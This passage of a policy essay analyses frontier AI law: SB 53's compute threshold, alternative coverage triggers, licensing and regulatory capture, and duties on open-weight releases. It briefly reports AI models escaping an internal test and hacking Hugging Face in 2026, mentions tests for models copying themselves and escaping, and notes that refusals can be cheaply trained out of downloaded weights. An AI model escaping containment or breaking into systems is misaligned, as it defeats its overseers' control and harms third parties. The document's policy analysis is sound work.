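Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. Suppose Tallis spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a teacher and 10^25 on a student. SB 53 counts the compute used for a model's original training run and any later modifications, but its text doesn't mention the teacher's compute, so on the most natural reading the student falls outside the law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled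 from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Fine-tuning leaves a smaller gap. Suppose another company fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is above 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. Neither company has, so neither would have duties under the Act for this model.

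The training-compute total excludes computing done when a model is used. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a task many times and keep the best result. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, 30 million tokens take 6 × 10^18 operations. That is less than a ten-millionth of 10^26, but in this test that much computing could make the difference between failure and success.

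Ansari describes a hypothetical capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training, but only 10^24 if the developer compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. He concludes that thresholds remain useful for screening models before release, but governments need other rules for what happens after it.

### What Kaplan disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

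*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes the later rounds of training that SB 53 counts. Unless the company counts differently from the statute, the models are below the threshold even with those rounds included.

Anthropic is probably still covered, because a single model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement was about most of the year's models and allowed for larger ones. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27. Even if that guess is ten times too high, Mythos 5 is above the threshold. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million.

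This brings in the company, but not everything the company makes. Suppose Tallis trains its planned model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then, with better methods, a second model that is more capable but takes only 6 × 10^25. SB 53 treats them very differently:

| Duty under SB 53 | Larger model (2 × 10^26) | Smaller, more capable model (6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover it | Need not cover it |
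| Published report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Required | Encouraged |
| Protection for staff who warn of catastrophic danger | Applies | Does not apply to warnings about this model |

If Tallis had trained only the second model, it would have had no duties, whatever its revenue. The amended RAISE Act uses the same trigger and mostly the same text, so the result in New York is the same. The EU would presume that both models pose systemic risk.

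In practice the gap may be smaller than the table suggests. The California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company that writes one for its largest model has little reason to leave out its most capable one. But the legislature made reporting mandatory because it found voluntary reporting too inconsistent across companies to protect the public, and a law that misses a company's most capable model does not serve that purpose well.

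In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The hack is weaker evidence against the compute threshold than it might appear. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That need not refer to compute, since a break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside the Act's definition of a critical safety incident however large the models were. Lowering the compute threshold also would not make the changes OpenAI wants. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to reach models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

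### Capability and harm

Even a regulator who could measure capability perfectly would predict harm badly. How much damage a model can do depends heavily on whether it only answers questions or can also log in to a hospital's computers, whether the developer watches for misuse, and whether potential victims have updated their software. Newsom made a version of this complaint when he vetoed SB 1047. Specialised models make the problem worse, because a protein-design model may need only a tiny fraction of a general chatbot's compute and still matter more for biological weapons.

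But some kinds of harm do require a capable model. A model can't help anyone build a virus without useful information about viruses, and even a model with a great deal of that information may never do so. High capability alone is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but not to treat it as dangerous.

How much the weak links matter depends on what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. Reporting on a harmless model would take some of Tallis's staff time, whereas a ban on training it would deprive the public of all of its benefits. The same imperfect measure can therefore be good enough for a disclosure rule and far too crude for a compute cap. Critics miss this when they treat all compute thresholds alike, and so do supporters when they defend a cap by saying that a threshold is only a filter.

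### Other triggers

If compute is a bad trigger, legislators need to know whether anything else is better. The main candidates differ in what they cost to check, how easily a developer can get around them, and when anyone knows the answer:

| Trigger | Cost of checking | Main way around it | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, if developers report honestly | Efficient methods, distillation, more computing at the time of use | Roughly, before training |
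| Capability tests | High | Short or easy tests | After at least some training |
| Company revenue | Low | Few for an established company, but it misses small ones | Before training |
| Company research spending | Low to moderate | Classifying research as something else | Before training |
| Number of users | Low | Using the model only inside the company | After release |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. The first draft of SB 1047 used performance as a backstop to catch smaller models, but the final bill dropped that clause. Testing is difficult, however, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the testing organisation METR, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer could also miss a dangerous ability without cheating.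 If the British institute had stopped its simulated attack at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded that no model could complete the attack. A law that used tests as its trigger would have to specify how many tokens a test must allow, and developers would have a reason to argue for a low number.

Kaplan's article discusses pre-training loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories use limits on loss and other measurements to pace their own progress. Loss reflects efficiency gains in pre-training that a count of operations misses. But it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could improve a model a great deal without changing its loss.

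Regulating the company avoids having to sort models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with research spending as a possible trigger. A large laboratory can't easily hide its size. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the $140 million per run worked out above, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations. Anthropic would still exceed any plausible spending threshold if its researchers found a cheaper way to train.

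A trigger based on the company rather than the model also suits dangers that can't be traced to a single model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three features of a laboratory as a whole: how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

A threshold based on company size can miss a small company with a powerful model. By the efficiency estimate above, a team with $4 million could in two years match what $140 million buys now, and no sensible revenue or spending threshold would cover it. A size threshold can also cover firms whose research is harmless. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, tries to address both problems. It lists several signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, yearly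 AI research spending above $500 million, more than 500 AI staff and training compute above 10^26, and adds a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. This approach is probably more accurate than any single number, but a startup would need legal advice to find out whether it was covered.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and release. Because these standards would apply to every company, they would need no compute threshold, and no company would be exempt for falling below one. But they would also cover the small developers that SB 53 deliberately spared, so the cost would depend heavily on how demanding the baseline was.

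### No rule, a lower line or a different trigger

Opponents who say that a compute threshold misses dangerous models, as Newsom did in his veto message, are giving a reason to widen the law. To argue for having no rule, they need another premise, such as that the danger is negligible or that no workable trigger exists. An optimist may well believe the danger is negligible, but then the argument depends on that estimate of risk rather than on the choice of threshold. The claim that no workable trigger exists looks wrong for disclosure laws, since a rule based on company size would cost little to administer and would cover the laboratories that train nearly all of today's most capable models.

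The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. At 10^25 operations, SB 53 would probably cover most of the Claude models that Kaplan described, and its revenue threshold would still exempt small developers from the heavier duties. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in only about 15 months. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more models that nobody has reason to worry about.

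For the kind of law that now exists, a company's research spending seems a better trigger than training compute. If spending decided who was covered, and the duties applied to a company's most capable models whatever their training compute, Tallis could not avoid the law by becoming more efficient. Training compute would still be useful as an early warning that a very large run was about to start. Only capability tests come close to justifying a decision to block a release, and their present state is a reason for caution about rules that allow it. The weakening of the compute threshold does the most damage to proposals that depend on compute alone, such as caps in an international treaty.

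Opponents are also partly responsible for how rigid the present threshold is. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold each year, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators replaced the attorney general's power with yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology. Keeping such decisions with elected legislators is defensible, but it makes an outdated threshold harder to replace.

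The California Department of Technology has to consider three criteria in its first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027: whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, whether the definition is simple and whether outsiders can check it. Those criteria favour company size over capability tests, and they count against compute as long as only the developer knows how much it used. The department stopped taking public comments at the start of June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

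## Whether licensing would entrench the largest companies

None of the American frontier laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Several people have asked Congress for a law that would, and the usual objection is that licensing would protect the companies that already have licences. People can make this objection without thinking that catastrophe is unlikely, and some critics make it because they expect AI to become extremely powerful.

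### The 2023 proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request for AI licensing to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He asked for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and standard tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape. He said compute would be the easiest threshold to use, but he preferred one based on capability. He asked the senators not to hold back small companies and open-source projects.

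Anderljung and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. The paper called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some way of enforcing the standards. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, quotes the two enforcement methods it considered. An authority could identify and punish violations, or governments could try "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". The paper treated licensing as one option, suitable only for the riskiest work.

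Belfield set out a fuller sequence in 2024, in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting a run, as companies do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Regulators could later decide whether to allow releases as well.

### The 2026 proposals

Proposals for pre-approval returned to Washington in 2026, mostly in weaker forms. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a government power to block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests. The details are in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Outside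 evaluators would review each company's risk assessments. If they found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the company had skipped the review, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill with a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

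OpenAI now wants less regulation than Altman requested in 2023. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates the company's June blueprint. The blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But the developer could release the model whatever CAISI found, or if CAISI missed its deadline.

Two House bills from July would give the government other powers. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), that act would have the Commerce Department license auditors rather than models, and the very largest developers would have to hire those auditors. Under the other bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

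The Anthropic and Senate proposals would let the government block a model's release, but the developer could go ahead if officials did nothing, whereas under a licence it would have to wait for approval. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a licence, because an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, but Anthropic's framework is milder. A slow or understaffed agency would do newcomers much more harm under a licence than under a power to block.

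The federal government may already be running something close to a licensing system. President Trump's June order forbids anyone to read it as authorising mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution, and it replaced a more ambitious draft that he had withdrawn. But Dean Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. By late June, he wrote, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass.

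Ball has an interest in the matter, since he announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he was going to work for OpenAI, one of the companies under review. But Conner (2026) used much the same description in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

### How a licence could shut out rivals

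A licence imposes costs that don't shrink with the size of the company. Suppose approval costs $15 million per model, for safety tests, secure facilities and lawyers. The figure is invented, as are the budgets:

| Developer | Yearly budget | Approval of one model as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | $40 million | 37.5% |
| Tallis | $2 billion | 0.75% |
| One of the largest laboratories | $40 billion | 0.04% |

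The wait could cost the startup even more. If approval takes six months, the startup spends another $20 million on salaries and rented chips with nothing to sell, bringing the total to seven-eighths of its yearly budget. Tallis has older models to sell while it waits.

A transparency law also has fixed costs, but it doesn't make companies wait for approval. If the paperwork cost $1 million, that would be 2.5% of the startup's budget, and SB 53 would exempt the startup from most of the work.

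Incumbents also know more than the regulator. Most people who can test frontier models properly have worked for a company that builds them. At the 2023 hearing, when Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations. Khan thinks staff will almost unavoidably move between CAISI and the laboratories, and notes that OpenAI's blueprint proposes hiring from industry but includes no specific rules on conflicts of interest. The blueprint would also have CAISI develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates.

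Khan expects influence over the tests to last longer than influence over the statute, because the tests determine what counts as dangerous. A company could gain an advantage without anyone lying. If its engineers helped design a test around the safeguards they already use, their model would pass easily, while a rival with a different but equally safe design might need months of extra work.

The White House review shows how incumbents can gain an advantage even under a voluntary system. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials finished a framework for reviewing models on 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.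 It was still secret in mid-October. The letter doesn't show that any small developer has lost business, but developers that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for the review, and some of their largest rivals have seen it.

### Stigler's theory and other licensed industries

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation and usually get rules that serve them. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organise, hire lobbyists and remember which politicians helped, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't. Stigler's list of favours an industry may seek includes control over who can enter it and the suppression of substitutes, as when butter producers try to hold back margarine.

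People with good motives can support the same rule as people who would profit from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, and Andreessen applied the idea to AI regulation in 2023. The comparison helps explain how a coalition forms, but the bootleggers' support doesn't prove that the law is bad.

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which began deciding in 1938 which airlines could fly between American states. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, applies the same example to AI, noting that in 40 years the board never approved a new airline for the main long-distance routes. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, new airlines started up and average fares fell.

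The airline example is a weaker argument against AI licensing than it looks. The board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, so existing airlines could object that a newcomer would take their passengers. The FAA handled safety separately. Airlines needed its approval both before and after deregulation in 1978, and many newcomers got it. None of the AI proposals would let an official reject a model because the market already has enough of them.

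Regulatory capture can also harm the public without keeping competitors out. When the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, it left much of the work to Boeing's employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute similarly feared that the proposals at Altman's hearing would lead to a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let licensed companies carry on as before without real liability when their systems went wrong.

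Drug regulation provides better evidence that a safety licence can favour large companies. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug works before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed, though critics replied that other countries had seen declines too. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the rules had badly damaged research at small American drug companies, while large ones suffered less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

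Small biotechnology firms still discover many new drugs, but they often sell them to larger companies that can pay for the trials. An AI industry that worked this way would still have inventive startups, but the incumbents would decide which of the startups' ideas reached the public. Drug licensing has also prevented serious harm. In the early 1960s, an American reviewer refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

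Nuclear power shows how expensive licensing can become. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million applying for approval of a design. Few startups could afford such an application. Licensing is only part of the reason new reactors are rare, since construction costs and cheap gas have also discouraged them.

The effect of a safety licence on competition seems to depend mainly on how much proof it requires and how long approval takes. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. An AI model that waited even one year could fall far behind its competitors, so a licence anywhere near as slow as drug approval would work much like a ban.

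### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would concentrate the industry and also fail to stop dangerous developers. Those developers would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. This monitoring would work only as long as training a dangerous model takes an unusual amount of computing.

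They note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open models, cost under $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. That comes to about 553,000 chip-hours, or $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they cite and $2.3 million at the highest. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure. They concede that requiring licences only for the most powerful models might be more feasible, but argue that this would gain "a few years" at most, and that enforcing it against unwilling developers would give governments extraordinary powers.

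The objection has become stronger since then. A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year for recent models. At that rate, a capability that costs $140 million to train today would cost under $1 million in less than three years.

This is a good argument against using a licence to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently, but a weaker one against a licence that gives officials an early look at each new ability. The first companies to reach a new ability are likely to be few and easy to find. A year's warning could let software companies fix weaknesses before the ability became cheap.

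Cheaper training also changes whom a licence hurts. The hypothetical $15 million approval would add about 11% to the cost of a $140 million training run. Two years later, when training a model with the same ability costs about $4 million, approval would cost almost four times as much as the training.

Whether a newcomer would need a license depends on what triggers the requirement. A fixed compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt a capable model trained with less compute, but a capability threshold, which Altman preferred, would still cover it. The capability threshold tracks danger most closely, but it can also be the hardest on newcomers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger based on the company instead, which would spare newcomers but miss a dangerous model from a small company.

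### Exempting small companies

Supporters of licensing reply that their thresholds exempt small companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic's proposal would cover only a small number of developers. For transparency laws, this reply almost fully answers the concern about entrenchment, because a startup that outgrows the exemption still needs no permission to compete.

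Exempting smaller companies answers less of the case against licences, because the exemption ends just as a company becomes a serious rival. Khan describes OpenAI's audit and evaluation requirements as "a tollbooth" at the point where a startup tries to enter the frontier tier. A high threshold solves most of the fixed-cost problem, since a company with $500 million in revenue might be able to bear a cost of $15 million, or 3% of that revenue. But the company could still lose months waiting for approval and face tests that its larger competitors had helped write.

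Another reply is that the price of computing has already concentrated the industry. Belfield expected training runs to cost billions of dollars, which no startup, university or open-source group could raise, and thought compliance would add only a small fraction to that cost. On this view, a licence would exclude hardly anyone whom the cost of training hadn't already excluded. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that markets linked to AI, such as search and app stores, became highly concentrated without government regulation. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

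Leaving an industry alone doesn't keep it competitive, but an existing barrier to entry is no reason to add another, particularly if the existing one is getting lower. Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models suggests that they have. The cost of the very largest training runs may still keep newcomers from leading the field, but it is much less of an obstacle to matching what the leaders could do two years earlier. A licence that covered those older abilities could therefore do real damage to competition.

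Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture in their own paper, which shows that people can support licensing without ignoring its risks. But this acknowledgement protects newcomers only if legislators act on it by adopting safeguards.

### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, whose duties would have fallen on the largest developers. The regulatory capture argument seems to predict the opposite, that large companies would welcome regulation. Amodei recalls having mixed feelings about the bill.

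This is good evidence that SB 1047 would not have favoured incumbents. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because the bill did not require developers to get approval and so would have kept few rivals out. Under Stigler's theory, companies should seek rules that keep competitors out and resist rules that only cost them money. So OpenAI could have wanted licensing in 2023 and opposed a duty of care in 2024 without being inconsistent.

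OpenAI's later positions fit the theory less well. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and OpenAI's 2026 blueprint gives the evaluator no power to refuse. If licensing reliably held off competitors, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for it. Perhaps the company came to fear a regulator it could not control, or decided that speed mattered more.

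The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block releases, including Anthropic's, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports a split over a state bill on safety audits. A critic could answer that testing is cheaper for a company that already employs many safety researchers. That may be true, but a theory that explains support and opposition equally well is little help in predicting what a rule would do. The same caution applies to the charge that the companies' 2026 proposals to slow down together amount to a cartel.

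### Market power and political power

Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, worries that a licensed AI company could become powerful enough to take over a government. This goes beyond the usual concern about concentrated markets, which don't necessarily give anyone political power. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and airlines may pay too much for them, but nobody expects either company to take over a government.

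Like Ng, he starts from the claim that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose model. A company that must guarantee safety can therefore only keep the model private and sell access through a restricted service. Its own staff can still retrain the model, study its parameters, use it without limits and build better models with it, which widens the company's lead over everyone else.

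Howard expects that under licensing, people who want power will try to get the full models. Some will steal one or bribe an employee, and others will spend the roughly $100 million he thought a leading model cost in 2023. Others will seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. Since people can train models together over the internet, even on gaming computers, enforcement would eventually require monitoring everyone's computers. Law-abiding people would lose access to the full models while criminals and governments kept it. Howard fears this imbalance would lead to violence or subjugation, and he wants open models to counter it.

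He argues that if AI stalls, licensing may allow some capture of a fairly valuable industry, which "we can live with", but that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will be a disaster. His argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so a pessimist can't answer it by pointing to rapid progress.

Parts of Howard's argument have aged badly. He claims that developing a model can't be harmful because harm comes only from use, but in 2026 models escaped from tests inside the companies that were building them. His claim that "We have time" relies on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. A company can also keep its best model private where no licence is required. Licensing increases that company's advantage over the public if it stops other people from training a comparable model, or if staff keep using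 a model while the public waits for it to be approved.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay on licensing that if most people use models from a handful of companies, those companies gain subtle forms of power. They decide what the models may discuss, can shift their users' opinions, and can dismiss critics as outsiders who have never worked with the strongest systems. Transparency laws such as SB 53 reduce this last advantage, because the summaries that large developers must publish give outsiders more information to support their arguments.

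Governments can gain too much power as well. If Ball's account of the Fable episode is right, officials withdrew a leading company's product without a published standard. Even if the security concerns were valid, a company in that position has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the administration. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to act only on listed violations, go to court for a remedy, and treat equally capable models alike.

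These safeguards limit officials but do little to help a startup. Other choices affect competition more:

| Design choice | Effect on new companies | Effect on political power |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers below a size threshold | Protects them until they grow | Little |
| Let a model out if the agency misses its deadline | Removes the risk of endless delay | Weakens the agency |
| Publish the tests | Lets them prepare as well as incumbents can | Makes favouritism easier to spot |
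| Make the agency go to court to block a model | Helps those that can afford lawyers | Limits officials |
| Have the government do the testing | Cuts their costs if the state pays | Reduces companies' influence over testers; increases officials' |
| Cover models used only inside a company | Adds work for those above the threshold | Limits the companies' private advantage |

Publishing the tests helps on both counts, though officials may need to keep some details secret, such as questions about making a weapon. The deadline involves a harder trade-off. Khan points out that under OpenAI's version, the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, because a model nobody had time to examine could still be released. Khan suggests more funding, or a short extension instead of automatic release.

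Khan also questions whether private auditors are necessary. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the assessments itself, and no company would pay its own auditors. An early House draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects experts to cost more than computing, because the government would have to hire them away from the companies it was testing.

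## Whether developer duties would end the release of open-weight models

Howard wants open-weight models to balance the power of licensed companies. Many opponents of SB 1047 thought California could end the release of such models without requiring licences. An Nvidia researcher who signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, wrote that the bill would make it "far too risky" for big organisations to publish their weights. In a 2024 letter to Wiener, free-market groups including the International Center for Law & Economics warned of "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

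Suppose a developer expects to gain $30 million in goodwill, recruits and related sales by publishing its new model's weights, but sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that a stranger will use the model to cause a $50 billion disaster. If the developer has to pay for the disaster however careful it was, publishing costs it $50 million on average, more than it expects to gain, so it should keep the weights private. A company that only sells access faces the same danger, but it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and charge enough to cover the risk.

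Under a duty of reasonable care, Tallis would pay only if it had been careless, so it would compare its $30 million gain mainly with the cost of taking care. Whether a rational developer would still publish therefore depends on exactly what the law requires.

### SB 1047's duties, one at a time

Li objected most strongly to the shutdown duty. In her 2024 article for Fortune, she predicted that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. She expected students and academic researchers, who already have much less computing power than the big companies, to suffer further. Members of the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with over 50 other organisations, wrote that developers lose control of a model once a third party downloads it, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves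 to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

These two objections don't fit together well, since a developer that has lost control of a copy can't delete it. The Alliance was right about the technology. Downloaded weights run without any contact with the developer, so a duty to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

The first draft could be read that way, because it covered copies in the possession of "a person". A later amendment, reproduced in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, instead named the developer and the operators of computing clusters. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) assured open-source programmers that their downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch". But the definition in the same analysis still listed "a covered model" without saying whose, and required developer control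 only for modified versions. The final text required it for both the original model and modified versions. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, made the same point to Li about the version he had read.

A small part of Li's worry still applied to the California Legislature's final text, which required operators of very large clusters to be able to shut down models run by any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have cut off service to a company running a downloaded model on that scale, but it would not have affected a student with a copy on a university computer.

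The duty to maintain safeguards caused more trouble, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without its filters and train away its refusals. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues trained away the refusals of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with one GPU and less than $200.

The California Legislature's first draft required developers to keep reviewing their safeguards, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. No open-weight developer could have met that standard with the methods of 2024. The final text required only reasonable care and appropriate safeguards, which open-weight developers could provide, but it still treated open and closed releases differently in practice. If Tallis's model contained extensive knowledge about making viruses, Tallis might lawfully sell access to it behind good filters, but it might not be able to publish the weights, because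 a careful developer would have to assume that users would remove the safeguards.

Better engineering could narrow that gap. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data so that their models never learned it. The models, with about 7 billion parameters, withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so the method offers only partial protection.

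Responsibility for modified versions changed substantially between drafts. At first, a developer whose model had not passed the safety determination had to prevent people from using it to create a version that caused a critical harm. Transformer's *Wiener* reports the senator's promise that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. Calvin explained that, under the final text, people whose fine-tuning cost less than $10 million would have had no duties.

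The $10 million threshold protected those people well but did much less for the original developer, because removing safeguards may cost only a few hundred dollars. The separate compute condition for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, would have cost about $42 million to meet, assuming $140 million for 10^26 operations. Tallis would therefore have remained the only developer with duties in nearly every realistic case of misuse.

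The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, so a copy modified for $200 was, read literally, neither a covered model nor a derivative. That might have helped Tallis, but a court could still have found that Tallis's original model materially enabled the harm, and a cautious company would not have relied on the mistake.

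Certification was the worst of the early duties for open weights, because the positive safety determination had to hold even after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A closed developer that couldn't make the determination could rely on safeguards instead, but this was not a good alternative for an open-weight developer, whose safeguards also had to work against people who had the weights.

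In their letter, the free-market groups therefore reasonably criticized the text they had read, at least for models with real potential for harm. They mainly objected to the "limited duty exemption", a later name for the determination. The Assembly committee proposed deleting that exemption in June. The final text required no certification before release, though it still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Mark Lemley, in his interview with Stanford Law School, thought the changes had helped open-source developers but that compliance would still be "a significant burden".

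### The laws now in force

Under California's SB 53, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The developer must therefore publish a report on the model, just as a closed developer must. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect weights from theft, but this applies only to "unreleased" weights, so it does not prevent them from releasing weights. The law has no shutdown duty and does not forbid any release.

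A company that releases open weights can't see what strangers do with its model, but California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, and the statute does not require developers to monitor other people's copies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's approval memo, which allows a developer to explain the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm. It exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI, which addresses one of Li's worries in that state.

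The version Hochul first signed would have barred large developers from deploying a model if that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra. This would have affected open-weight releases in much the same way as the final SB 1047, but the 2026 amendments replaced the ban with disclosure duties.

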